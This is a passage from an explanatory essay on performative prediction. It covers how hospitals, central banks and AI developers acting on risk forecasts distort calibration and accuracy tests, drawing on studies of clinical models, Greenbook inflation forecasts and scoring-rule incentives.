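Responding to a warning can have a large effect on the outcome. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated a hospital programme in which staff intervened when a patient's risk score crossed a threshold. At the threshold, the programme reduced the chance that a patient would need more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, but an evaluator who ignored a reduction of that size could easily mistake it for an error in the score.

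In real hospitals, nobody sees what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, therefore used simulations. They built a correctly specified model in groups of 1,000 untreated people, about 20% of whom had the outcome it predicted, and then tested it in new groups:

| People treated | Effect of treatment | Observed events ÷ predicted events |
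|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 |
| 50%, at random | Halves the odds | 0.79 |
| 50%, mostly at higher risk | Halves the odds | 0.76 |
| 75%, mostly at higher risk | Cuts the odds by 70% | 0.49 |

In the last row, a sound model seems to predict about twice as many events as occur. Treating mostly high-risk people also makes it harder to tell who will have the event, because treatment brings their risk closer to everyone else's.

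### Does it help to test only untreated patients?

Leaving out treated patients is the medical equivalent of leaving out withheld models. In most of the simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, excluding these patients brought the ratio back to about 1.00. But when treatment went mainly to high-risk people, few high-risk people remained in the sample, so a ratio near 1.00 was little evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts that mattered most.

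Excluding the treated cases failed badly when treatment also depended on a strong risk factor that the model lacked. The ratio among the untreated was then 0.39, compared with 0.76 when the researchers ignored treatment. Removing the affected cases can therefore make the error larger, and the same problem arises when a release committee knows more than the forecaster.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) sets out when evaluators can judge a model's accuracy from untreated patients alone. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat must be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. If that condition fails but the resulting bias stays constant over time, evaluators can still detect a decline in accuracy, because the bias cancels out when they compare periods. However, they can't tell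 whether the model was accurate to begin with.

One example is a sepsis alert that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner. Doctors' willingness to engage with the alert depended on their earlier experience with it. Developers' trust in a risk forecaster may change in a similar way, so two forecasts of 10%, made a year apart, might lead to different safeguards.

### Low risk because of treatment

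Medical forecasts can also mislead when they are used to decide whether to change a patient's care. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Researchers hoped to use it to identify patients who could safely stay at home. The model assigned low risks to patients with asthma because they had often received intensive hospital care. Those forecasts described their risk with that care, which they would have lost if they had been sent home.

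The same ambiguity affects QRISK3, a model that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. It estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, but its developers ignored whether patients started taking statins in that time. Someone may have a low score partly because similar people later took the drugs. Similarly, a low incident rate among heavily safeguarded AI models would be weak evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

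### Can a good score after deployment be a bad sign?

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not improved their decisions. The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If doctors change one group's treatment and the treatment has an effect, that group's event rate changes, so the same forecast can't match the rate both before and after. The model can therefore stay calibrated only if doctors change nothing or change a treatment that has no effect.

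The poor forecaster in the invented example is consistent with this result. The 10% forecasts are calibrated only after the decisions, because the extra safeguards cut those models' incident rate from 20% to 10%. Even these flawed forecasts help, because releasing all 100 models without using the forecasts would lead to 12.8 expected incidents instead of 6.8.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examined the AUC, the chance that a model gave a higher predicted risk to someone who has the event than to someone who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A falling AUC can be a sign of success when doctors begin treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated. In the invented example, the accurate forecaster's AUC would be about 0.80 if the developer released everything with standard safeguards. After the developer acts on the warnings, it falls to 0.49, below the poor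 forecaster's 0.65.

The opposite can happen when a bad forecast leads doctors to withhold help. In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most don't get it. They die even sooner, which makes the model's ranking of patients by survival more accurate. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harmful policies could raise the AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by more than 0.1.

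A developer that restricts risky models usually makes the forecasts it is responding to less likely to come true. If it trusted only forecasters with well-calibrated records, it could dismiss those whose warnings had prevented the most harm.

### Retraining can make the forecasts worse

When a model's predictions no longer match outcomes, the usual remedy is to refit it to recent data. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response when treatment caused the mismatch. The same problem arises in the invented example, where correcting the forecasts along the fitted line turned 40% into 0.8%.

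Refitting can also entrench a bad forecast, as Balcarcel and colleagues show with a hypothetical case. A model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital reserves a form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients die without it, and when researchers retrain the model on their deaths, its estimate falls to 0%. Vaid and colleagues simulated repeated updating with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. According to HealthDay (2023), the specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9 to 39 percent after retraining, so it raised more false alarms about patients who survived.

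### Real forecasts can also be too high

Policy feedback can make a good forecaster look bad, so a bad forecaster can use it as an excuse. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 38 studies of three American models that predict heart disease or, in one case, heart disease and stroke. All three predicted too many cases. The average ratio of observed to predicted events ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, depending on the model and the patients' sex, and the overprediction was greatest for people at high risk.

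Better treatment could explain this pattern. The models relied partly on data from the 1970s, before statins were available, and doctors give preventive drugs mainly to high-risk patients. But the evidence for this explanation was weak. Damen and colleagues expected the overestimates to grow over time if treatment was responsible, but they couldn't confirm this. For the newest model, errors were similar whether studies included or excluded people already taking preventive drugs. Few studies recorded who started treatment later, so treatment may still have contributed. Other possible causes include missed cases and differences between the populations.

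The right correction depends on why event rates are lower than predicted. Damen and colleagues recommend adjusting the models to local event rates, which often brought predictions much closer to outcomes. That makes sense if the population has a lower underlying risk. But if the rates are low because many people take statins, an adjusted model would understate the risk of going without them. A doctor who used it to decide on treatment might then withhold the drugs that had kept the rates low.

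## Can a forecaster who anticipates the decision still look biased?

A forecaster who knows that a high estimate will change the release decision could report the risk that will remain after that change, so that the forecast and the outcome describe the same thing. But the remaining risk depends partly on the report, so the forecaster needs a number that will still be right after people act on it. Sometimes no such number exists. Even when one does, a forecaster who wants to minimize error may do better by reporting a different number, and will then fail the standard tests.

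### Is there always a forecast that comes true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence outcomes.

Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, showed that a public forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when the public forecast is f, with forecasts and outcomes both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. The difference R(f) − f can't be negative when f is 0, and it can't be positive when f is 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some f from 0 to 1. That f is called a fixed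 point, or a self-consistent forecast.

Suppose a developer adds more safeguards when the reported risk is higher, so that reporting a risk of f, between 10% and 50%, for one model leads to a realised risk of 50% − f. A report of 10% then leads to a risk of 40%, and a report of 40% leads to a risk of 10%. The report equals the realised risk only at 25%.

At most one forecast can be self-consistent when a higher forecast always lowers the risk, but several can be when forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match it.

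A forecaster may be unable to find a self-consistent forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know all of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the developer in the example halved its response because it only half believed the forecaster, 25% would no longer be right. In Palacio-Vera's own model, correct public forecasts are sometimes possible without this knowledge, but people in that model revise their expectations after each error, whereas a developer releases a given model only once. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

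### What happens at a sharp cut-off?

The 1954 proofs don't work if R jumps, and a release rule with a cut-off makes it jump. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident if released, and the developer withholds any model with a reported risk of 20% or more. If the report is below 20%, the developer releases the model and the risk is 40%. Otherwise, the developer withholds it and the risk is zero, so no report matches the resulting risk.

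The forecaster could toss a coin and report either 19.9% or 20%. The developer would then release half of such models, and 20% of all such models would cause an incident. An evaluator who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find perfect calibration. Yet the forecaster would know that every report was wrong by about 20 points, and a coin toss would determine whether the public was exposed to a 40% risk.

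Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised forecasts can be calibrated in this way however abruptly people react. The forecaster can learn from experience, without knowing the reaction in advance. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

Perdomo also shows that such calibration may be worth little. In one example, an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates randomly between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.25, and no constant forecast would score worse. Always forecasting 0% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

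The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Simon's argument can't be applied to discrete things such as choices. The cut-off example supports his objection, since releasing and withholding are discrete choices. But the forecast is a probability, and if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the cut-off lies, the probability of an incident can change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the chance of release falls steadily from 100% at a report of 10% to zero at a report of 30%. At a report of 20%, the developer has a 50% chance of releasing the model, so the overall risk is half the 40% risk if released, or 20%, which matches the report.

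The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends avoiding the problem by making conditional forecasts, such as a 40% risk if the developer releases the model. But nobody could check that forecast if the developer then withheld the model.

### When the forecaster can't predict the reaction

Uncertainty about the reaction can make a self-consistent forecast possible, but it also gives the forecaster a reason to report something else. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu built a model of this, prompted by persistent errors in the inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff. Their forecaster makes unconditional forecasts, and wants only to minimise the expected squared error. The outcome is

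y = θ + a + ε

Here θ, the "state", is what the outcome would be on average if the decision-maker did nothing, and only the forecaster sees it. The decision-maker's action is a, and ε is noise that nobody can predict. The decision-maker wants the outcome to be close to a known target, and chooses

a = x(target − E[θ | f])

where E[θ | f] is the decision-maker's estimate of the state after seeing the forecast. The number x is the strength of the reaction. If x is 1, the action closes the whole gap between the estimated state and the target, and if x is 0.5 it closes half. The forecaster knows the mean of x, called μ, and its variance, τ², but not the value it will take this time.

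Suppose a developer aims for no more than 20 minor incidents a month, and a model would cause 30 if the developer did nothing. Assume for now that the developer takes the forecast f at face value, so its action changes the number of incidents by x(20 − f). The reaction strength x has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. A forecast of 26.7 would be right on average, because it is 6.7 above the target and the developer would on average prevent half that many incidents, leaving 26.7 of the original 30.

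But the further the forecast is above 20, the larger the developer's response, and the harder it is to predict how many incidents the response will prevent. The expected squared error is

(average error)² + τ²(f − 20)² + Var(ε)

With a forecast of 26.7, the first term is zero and the second is 4.44. If the forecaster reports 26.4 instead, there will be 26.8 incidents on average. The first term rises to 0.18, but the second falls to 4.07, so their sum falls to about 4.26, the lowest it can go. The forecaster's best report is therefore slightly too low on average, even though they have no wish to err on the low side.

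### What if the decision-maker sees through the forecast?

A developer that knows its forecaster does this will correct for it when reading the forecast, which gives the forecaster a reason to adjust the forecast again. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu solve for the equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's. The average error is then

E[y − f | θ] = (1 − √(1 − 4τ²))/2 · (θ − target)

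When τ² is 0.1, this is about 11% of the gap between the state and the target. The forecast for the model above would be 1.13 incidents too low on average. If the state had been 10 incidents below the target, the forecast would have been 1.13 too high on average, because the forecasts are always biased towards the target. If gaps above and below the target balanced out over many forecasts, a simple bias test would detect no bias.

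The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression would still show a problem. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's formula for its slope simplifies to

slope = (1 − μ) / [(1 + √(1 − 4τ²))/2 − μ]

The top is how much the average outcome rises when the state rises by one unit. The bottom is how much the forecast rises. For a model with a state of 30, a target of 20 and τ² of 0.1, the results are:

| Mean reaction strength (μ) | Forecast | Average outcome | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope |
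|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.87 | 25.0 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 20.87 | 22.0 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 19.37 | 20.5 | −0.80 |

The average error is 1.13 in every row, but the slopes differ widely. When the developer reacts strongly, outcomes end up close to the target whatever the state was. The true differences between outcomes are then so small that the forecaster's lean towards the target can outweigh them. At a mean strength of 0.95, the slope is negative and the forecast falls as the state gets worse, even though the forecaster knows every state exactly and responds optimally to the developer.

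In equilibrium, leaning towards the target doesn't help the forecaster. The developer can work out the true state from the forecast, so its response is just as large and unpredictable as if the forecaster had reported the average outcome. Excluding the noise, the expected squared error for the 30-incident model is 11.3. It would be 10 if the forecaster could commit in advance to reporting the average outcome and the developer believed it. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu note that a forecaster who can commit can be better off, but their model assumes that the forecaster can't.

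This bias requires both feedback and uncertainty. If the developer ignored the forecasts, its unpredictable actions would make the errors larger but not biased. If the forecaster knew exactly how the developer would react, the bias would disappear and the slope would be 1. When τ² is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average error is only 1% of the gap. But a strong reaction can still move the slope away from 1, to 1.25 at a mean strength of 0.95.

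In the invented example of 100 models, the developer's precautions made accurate forecasts look too high. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's forecaster allows for the precautions and reports too low a number whenever the state is above the target. So an evaluator can't assume that feedback always makes forecasters look alarmist.

### Why a known reaction isn't enough for yes-or-no events

A developer can remove uncertainty about its reaction by publishing an exact release rule and keeping to it. This solves the problem in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model because a known action changes the average outcome but not the spread around it. It doesn't solve the problem for events that either happen or don't. If such an event has probability r, the variance of the outcome is r(1 − r), which is largest when r is 50% and zero when r is 0% or 100%. A forecaster who can change r can therefore also change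 how predictable the event is.

Take the model whose realised risk is 0.5 − f for reports between 10% and 50%, and suppose that the forecaster knows this formula exactly. The expected Brier score is

(f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than the realised risk, and the second is the unpredictability of the event itself.

| Report (f) | Realised risk (r) | Penalty for inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
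|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.330 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 33% | 17% | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Substituting r = 0.5 − f gives an expected score of 3f² − 2f + 0.5, which is lowest, and therefore best, when f is one third. The self-consistent report of 25% is accurate, but reporting 33% gets a better score because the extra safeguards it prompts make an incident less likely and so easier to predict. An incident then happens only 17% of the time, so a forecaster with the best possible expected score would appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

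The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression would also reject these forecasts. Suppose two other models have realised risks of 0.4 − f and 0.6 − f. The best-scoring forecasts for them are 30% and 36.7%, which lead to realised risks of 10% and 23.3%. All three models lie on the line y = −0.5 + 2f, which has a slope of 2 instead of 1.

Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives the size of the error for any smooth reaction:

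f − r = r′(f) · (f − 0.5)

Here r′(f) is how much the realised risk changes per unit change in the report. The error is zero only if the report has no effect on the risk at that point, or if the report is 50%. When a higher report lowers the risk and the report is below 50%, the best-scoring report is higher than the realised risk.

Relative errors can be very large when events are rare. Suppose a model's realised risk is 0.02 − 0.1f, so each extra percentage point in the report lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point. The self-consistent report is 1.8%. The best-scoring report is 5.8%, about four times the realised risk of 1.4%. The serious incidents that developers worry about most are meant to be rare, so even a weak reaction to the forecast could matter.

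A cut-off can create a stronger incentive. If a developer withholds every model with a reported risk of at least 20%, and withheld models never cause incidents, a report of 20% guarantees a Brier score of 0.04. For a model with a true risk of 5%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.0475, which is worse. A forecaster who cared only about the score would report 20% for every model with a true risk above about 4.2%, including the one with a risk of 40%. The developer would withhold them all, and readers could no longer tell from the reports which of these models were riskier.

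Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't remove the problem in general. A rule is "strictly proper" if, like Brier's, it favours only honest reports when the forecaster can't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, the self-consistent report doesn't get the best score for some reactions, even when only one report is self-consistent. If the reaction is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with a score equivalent to Brier's, errors of more than 5–10% were common. They also design rules for yes-or-no events that make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence is limited.

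Treutlein and Hudson compare the forecaster to a trader in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A trader who already owns many securities that pay out if an event occurs can gain by buying one more at a slight loss, if the purchase makes the event more likely and so raises the value of the others. The last price the trader pays is then higher than the trader's real estimate of the probability.

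None of this shows that human forecasters behave this way. A forecaster who wanted only to tell the truth would report 25% in the main example and pass both a bias test and a calibration test. But a company that hired or promoted forecasters by their Brier scores would favour those who reported 33%, whether they had worked out the incentive or were just pessimistic.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

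Machine-learning researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". The field's founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes two standards for them. A prediction rule is performatively stable if, on the data that results when people act on its predictions, no other rule would have a smaller expected error. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a smaller expected error when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In the main example, 25% is stable and 33% is optimal. When predictions don't affect outcomes, the two standards are the same.

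Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time without feedback, and each percentage point the forecast is above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 70%, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. In their general solution, the stable forecast differs from 50% by b/(1 − k) and the optimal forecast by b/(1 − 2k), where b is how far the chance of heads would be from 50% without feedback and k is the strength of the feedback. With b = −0.5 and k = −1, these formulas give the forecasts of 25% and 33% in the release example.

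Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways of reducing error. A forecaster can learn, by fitting the world as it is, or steer, by pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict. The usual tests don't distinguish the two well. A forecaster who steers by reporting 33% looks inaccurate, while one who reports 25% passes, and neither result shows whether the reports led to good decisions.

An evaluator can use the outcomes that followed a forecast to check whether it is stable. Checking whether it is optimal is harder, because the evaluator would also need to know what would have happened after other reports. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Outcomes that match a report of 25% do not reveal that a report of 33% would have led to fewer incidents.

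Forecasters who learn from past outcomes do not always reach the stable forecast. Suppose that each new model has a realised risk of 0.5 − f, where f is the forecast, and the forecaster always reports the incident rate that followed the last report, measured over many similar models. Starting from 10%, the reports alternate between 10% and 40% forever. Their average error is zero, but the realised risk is high whenever the forecast is low, so the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is −1. If the realised risk were 0.4 − 0.5f, the reports would settle at 26.7%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions, given certain conditions on how the forecaster measures error.

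Learning gradually from the whole record is more reliable than reacting to the latest results. In the first case, a forecaster who reported the average rate over all earlier rounds would settle at 25%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows more generally that algorithms converge to performative stability if they have low "regret", meaning that over time they do almost as well as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If a developer had a long record of similar releases, its forecasters might therefore drift towards self-consistent reports, but AI models and release policies change so quickly that few releases are alike.

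### Does the economists' model fit a release decision?

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu designed their model for central banks, and its formulas can't be applied directly to AI releases. The formulas assume an outcome that can take any value and changes linearly with the action. Monthly counts of minor misbehaviour fit this fairly closely. Whether a model causes a serious incident doesn't, because it is a yes-or-no outcome, and the action changes its spread as well as its average. The two economists expect the feedback mechanism to work in more complicated settings, but the size and direction of the bias could be different. For example, the forecast in their model is too low when the state is above the target, but in the Brier-score example it is too high.

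In the economists' model, the decision-maker also learns about the state only from the forecast. The economists defend this assumption on the grounds that people hire forecasters because they lack the time or skill to study all the evidence themselves. But AI developers' leaders usually get more than a number. Anthropic's risk reports, for instance, set out test results and arguments alongside a verbal rating. If the leaders already knew everything the forecaster knew, changing the number would not change their decision. The forecaster would then have no reason to lean towards the target, and the model's best forecast would be unbiased even if the reaction were uncertain.

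Real cases probably lie in between. A busy executive may rely on the rating, while a safety committee reads the whole report. The rating can also convey less than the forecast in the economists' model, where the decision-maker can recover the exact state in equilibrium. A developer can't work out an exact risk from the word "low".

The assumption that the forecaster is unsure of the reaction seems realistic. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu give the example of committee members who disagree with one another. Developers' frameworks leave many decisions to their leaders' judgement, and companies have revised their thresholds between assessments. But the people who estimate the risk often work closely with those who decide, and may have a good idea of what decision a given rating will lead to. To estimate τ², an evaluator would need to know what the forecasters expected the company to do at the time,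 which published risk reports don't usually record.

The least realistic assumption may be that the strength of the reaction doesn't depend on the state. The economists acknowledge that a central bank might act more forcefully in a crisis, and assume independence as a simple starting point. Under release frameworks, the reaction depends on the state by design. A developer may do nothing about a model just below a threshold and add strict safeguards to one just above it, so the reaction is strongest for the models with the highest estimated risk.

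## What did economists learn from testing central bank forecasts?

Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation and economic growth in a document long known as the Greenbook. The forecasts assume a path for interest rates, often one close to the current rate. The committee reads the forecasts and then chooses the actual path, which affects inflation. Suppose the staff forecast 4% inflation if rates stay at 3%, and the committee raises rates to prevent it. If inflation is then 3.3%, the forecast looks too high, just as a risk estimate does when a developer responds to it with extra safeguards.

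The Federal Reserve's forecasts typically run five or six quarters ahead, and it keeps them confidential for five years, according to *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996). Outsiders can't react to a forecast when it is made, so it affects inflation mainly through the committee's decisions.

The staff could avoid the mismatch by forecasting what the committee will do. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, suggest that the staff may not want to predict policymakers' decisions explicitly, and that central banks may not want to publish such predictions. In practice, the Greenbook may mix conditional and unconditional forecasts. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point out that the staff choose the assumed path with some care and then adjust the forecasts by judgement. If those adjustments reflect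 how the staff expect the committee to react, the forecasts are partly unconditional.

### The Greenbook's record

The early evidence was very favourable to the Federal Reserve. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the Fed knew a good deal about future inflation that commercial forecasters did not. The 1996 version of the study, which used data up to 1991, found that when the two sets of forecasts differed, the best guess was usually close to the Fed staff's forecast. If commercial forecasters predicted 4% inflation and the staff predicted 5%, the best guess was about 5%. The staff's inflation forecasts, recorded in the Greenbook, also passed the standard Mincer-Zarnowitz tests.

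That success is hard to interpret. Faust and Leeper (2005) note in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* that a forecast that assumes the wrong interest rates shouldn't necessarily predict well, and that if it does, the forecasting process may be flawed. The poor forecaster in the example of 100 AI models similarly passed because the extra safeguards offset the forecaster's mistakes.

The staff's advantage later shrank. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, compared the staff's forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead with a naive forecast, the average inflation rate over the previous year. The staff's mean squared error was 38% of the naive forecast's in 1974–91 and 76% in 1992–2001, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. The staff's errors had become smaller, but the naive forecast's mean squared error had fallen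 faster, from 6.5 to 0.9, because inflation had become much steadier.

The staff's early lead may have come partly from knowing more than outsiders about what the committee was likely to do. That advantage would have shrunk as the Federal Reserve became more open about its policy in the 1990s. The staff kept their lead in forecasting the current quarter, which depends least on future policy and is where a large team of specialists helps most. An AI developer's forecasters might likewise beat outsiders partly because they know which safeguards are coming, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't show who understood the risk better.

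Rossi and Sekhposyan examined Greenbook inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2008. The traditional test, applied to the whole period, did not reject rationality, but their test, applied to moving 60-quarter windows, rejected it at every horizon. The forecasts had been too low in the 1970s, when oil prices rose unexpectedly, and too high in the 1980s and 1990s, so the errors cancelled out over the whole period. The forecasts' performance worsened during the 1990s, recovered around 2000 and broke down again around 2005.

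Rossi and Sekhposyan offer several explanations for the overestimates. Forecasters may have misjudged the committee's reaction and expected looser monetary policy than it adopted. They may also have underestimated the economy's capacity to grow or the effect of cheap Chinese imports. And if the economy changes abruptly, even sensible forecasters can look irrational while they work out whether the change is permanent.

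Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu extend the record to 2019, using forecasts made four quarters ahead. For each quarter since 1980, they calculate the average error over the previous ten years. This average stays on one side of zero for long periods and then changes sign. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope changes even more. It was about 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, dipped, and returned to 1 by the end of the 1990s. It then fell sharply, becoming significantly negative by the mid-2000s. For roughly the last ten years of the data it was indistinguishable from zero, meaning that high forecasts were no more likely than low ones to precede high inflation.

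Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show with a model that a forecaster who is unsure how the committee will react could produce these patterns, though they don't claim this is the only explanation. In *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, Capistrán (2008) attributes the changing bias to caution.

A very effective committee could also flatten the slope. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, describe a central bank that understands the economy well enough to keep inflation near its target, apart from unpredictable shocks. If its forecasts assumed unchanged interest rates, they would rise and fall with each new threat to inflation, while actual inflation would barely move. The slope would be close to zero even if every conditional forecast were right.

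### How Faust and Wright separate the two sources of error

To judge the staff fairly, an evaluator has to separate their mistakes from the effects of the committee's decisions. Faust and Wright's method starts by splitting the error of a conditional forecast in two:

outcome − conditional forecast = (outcome − unconditional forecast) + (unconditional forecast − conditional forecast)

The first part is an ordinary forecast error, which should be unpredictable if the staff used their information well. The second part arises because the staff assumed one interest rate and expected another. Faust and Wright take it to be proportional to the gap between the two rates:

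unconditional forecast − conditional forecast = β × (expected rate − assumed rate)

Here β is the effect the staff expect a one-point increase in the interest rate to have on inflation. Suppose the staff forecast 4% inflation assuming the rate stays at 3%, but privately expect the committee to raise it to 4%. If β is −0.5, their unconditional forecast is 3.5%. If inflation turns out to be 3.3%, the conditional forecast is 0.7 points too high. The assumed rate accounts for 0.5 points of that, and ordinary forecast error accounts for the other 0.2. Because interest rates affect inflation gradually, the full method uses a separate rate gap and a separate β for each quarter up to the one being forecast.

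The evaluator can see the conditional forecast, the assumed rate and the outcome, but not β or the rate that the staff expected. In the simpler version of the test, Faust and Wright take the expected rate from futures markets, where prices reflect what traders think interest rates will be. This assumes that traders and the central bank expect the same path. The evaluator then adds the rate gap to the usual efficiency regression:

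u = c + d·x + β·(expected rate − assumed rate) + residual

As before, u is the forecast error and x is something the staff knew, such as the forecast itself. The regression estimates β along with c and d. The rate gap accounts for the part of the error that comes from the interest-rate assumption, so c and d should again be zero if the forecaster is efficient.

### What if the market and the central bank disagree?

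Traders may not expect the same interest rates as the central bank, so Faust and Wright's second version replaces the expected rate with the rate the committee actually set. But the actual rate also reflects news that arrived after the forecast. If an oil shock raises inflation and the committee responds by raising rates, an ordinary regression can make it look as though higher rates cause inflation.

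The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that predicts the rate gap but is unrelated to the later news. One candidate is the difference between the futures rate and the assumed rate on the day of the forecast, which can't reflect an oil shock that came later. Faust and Wright use several instruments and test whether the instruments predict the forecast errors beyond what their link with the rate gap can explain. If they do, the staff failed to use available information about inflation, interest rates or both.

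An instrument is weak if it has little correlation with the variable it is supposed to predict. A forecast four quarters ahead involves five rate gaps, one for the current quarter and one for each of the next four. Interest-rate paths are smooth, so these gaps tend to rise and fall together, and the instruments can't separate their effects. Futures prices also predicted interest rates efficiently for only a quarter or two ahead.

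Weak instruments can make the test reject efficient forecasts too often. Faust and Wright therefore also report robust p-values, which remain valid when instruments are weak but give the test less power. The choice of p-value can change the conclusion. For Greenbook inflation forecasts two quarters ahead, one version of the test gave a conventional p-value of 0.05, which is borderline evidence of inefficiency, and a robust p-value of 0.57, which is no evidence of it.

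### What the test found

Faust and Wright applied the test to 85 Greenbook forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts from 1998 to 2003. In the version that relies on futures prices, allowing for interest rates made a large difference to the apparent size of the Greenbook's faults. The table gives the share of the squared error in its inflation forecasts that a constant and the forecast itself could explain:

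| Quarters ahead | Ignoring the interest-rate assumption | After allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | Less than 1% |
| 1 | 19% | 2% |
| 2 | 23% | 1% |
| 3 | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 21% | 3% |

An evaluator who ignored the assumption would have thought the staff could easily have improved their forecasts. The fall may overstate the effect of the assumption, because the rate gaps may also reflect genuine mistakes that happened to coincide with them. After the correction, the test still rejected efficiency for forecasts up to three quarters ahead. In many cases the rejection was stronger than before, because removing the effect of interest rates left less noise obscuring the remaining faults. Ignoring policy can therefore hide real inefficiency as well as make forecasts look inefficient when they are not.

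This version of the test showed considerable inefficiency in the Bank of England's growth forecasts but little in its inflation forecasts. The evidence against the bank disappeared when Faust and Wright stopped assuming that it agreed with the market. Some evidence remained against the Greenbook's growth forecasts for the current and next quarters. The evidence against its inflation forecasts was weak and did not hold with the robust p-values.

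These results have two possible explanations. The forecasts may have been inefficient and the second version too weak to detect it, especially with only 22 observations for the Bank of England. Alternatively, the central banks may have expected different interest rates than the market did, which would undermine the first version.

Faust and Wright (2008) warned that inefficiency may go undetected for longer if central banks report conditional forecasts instead of unconditional ones. Testing a conditional forecast requires stronger assumptions, and the test may still have little power. A central bank or AI developer could therefore make poor forecasts for years without failing a test designed to be fair to it.

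### Can readers work out the unconditional forecast?

Evaluators can't easily recover the unconditional forecast from the conditional one and test that instead. Faust and Leeper illustrate this with a bus driver whose passengers want to know when they will arrive. The driver says the trip will take 48 hours at 60 miles per hour, or an average of 40 hours at 80 miles per hour, with a 1% chance of a collision. The passengers still don't know when they will arrive, because they don't know how fast the driver intends to go.

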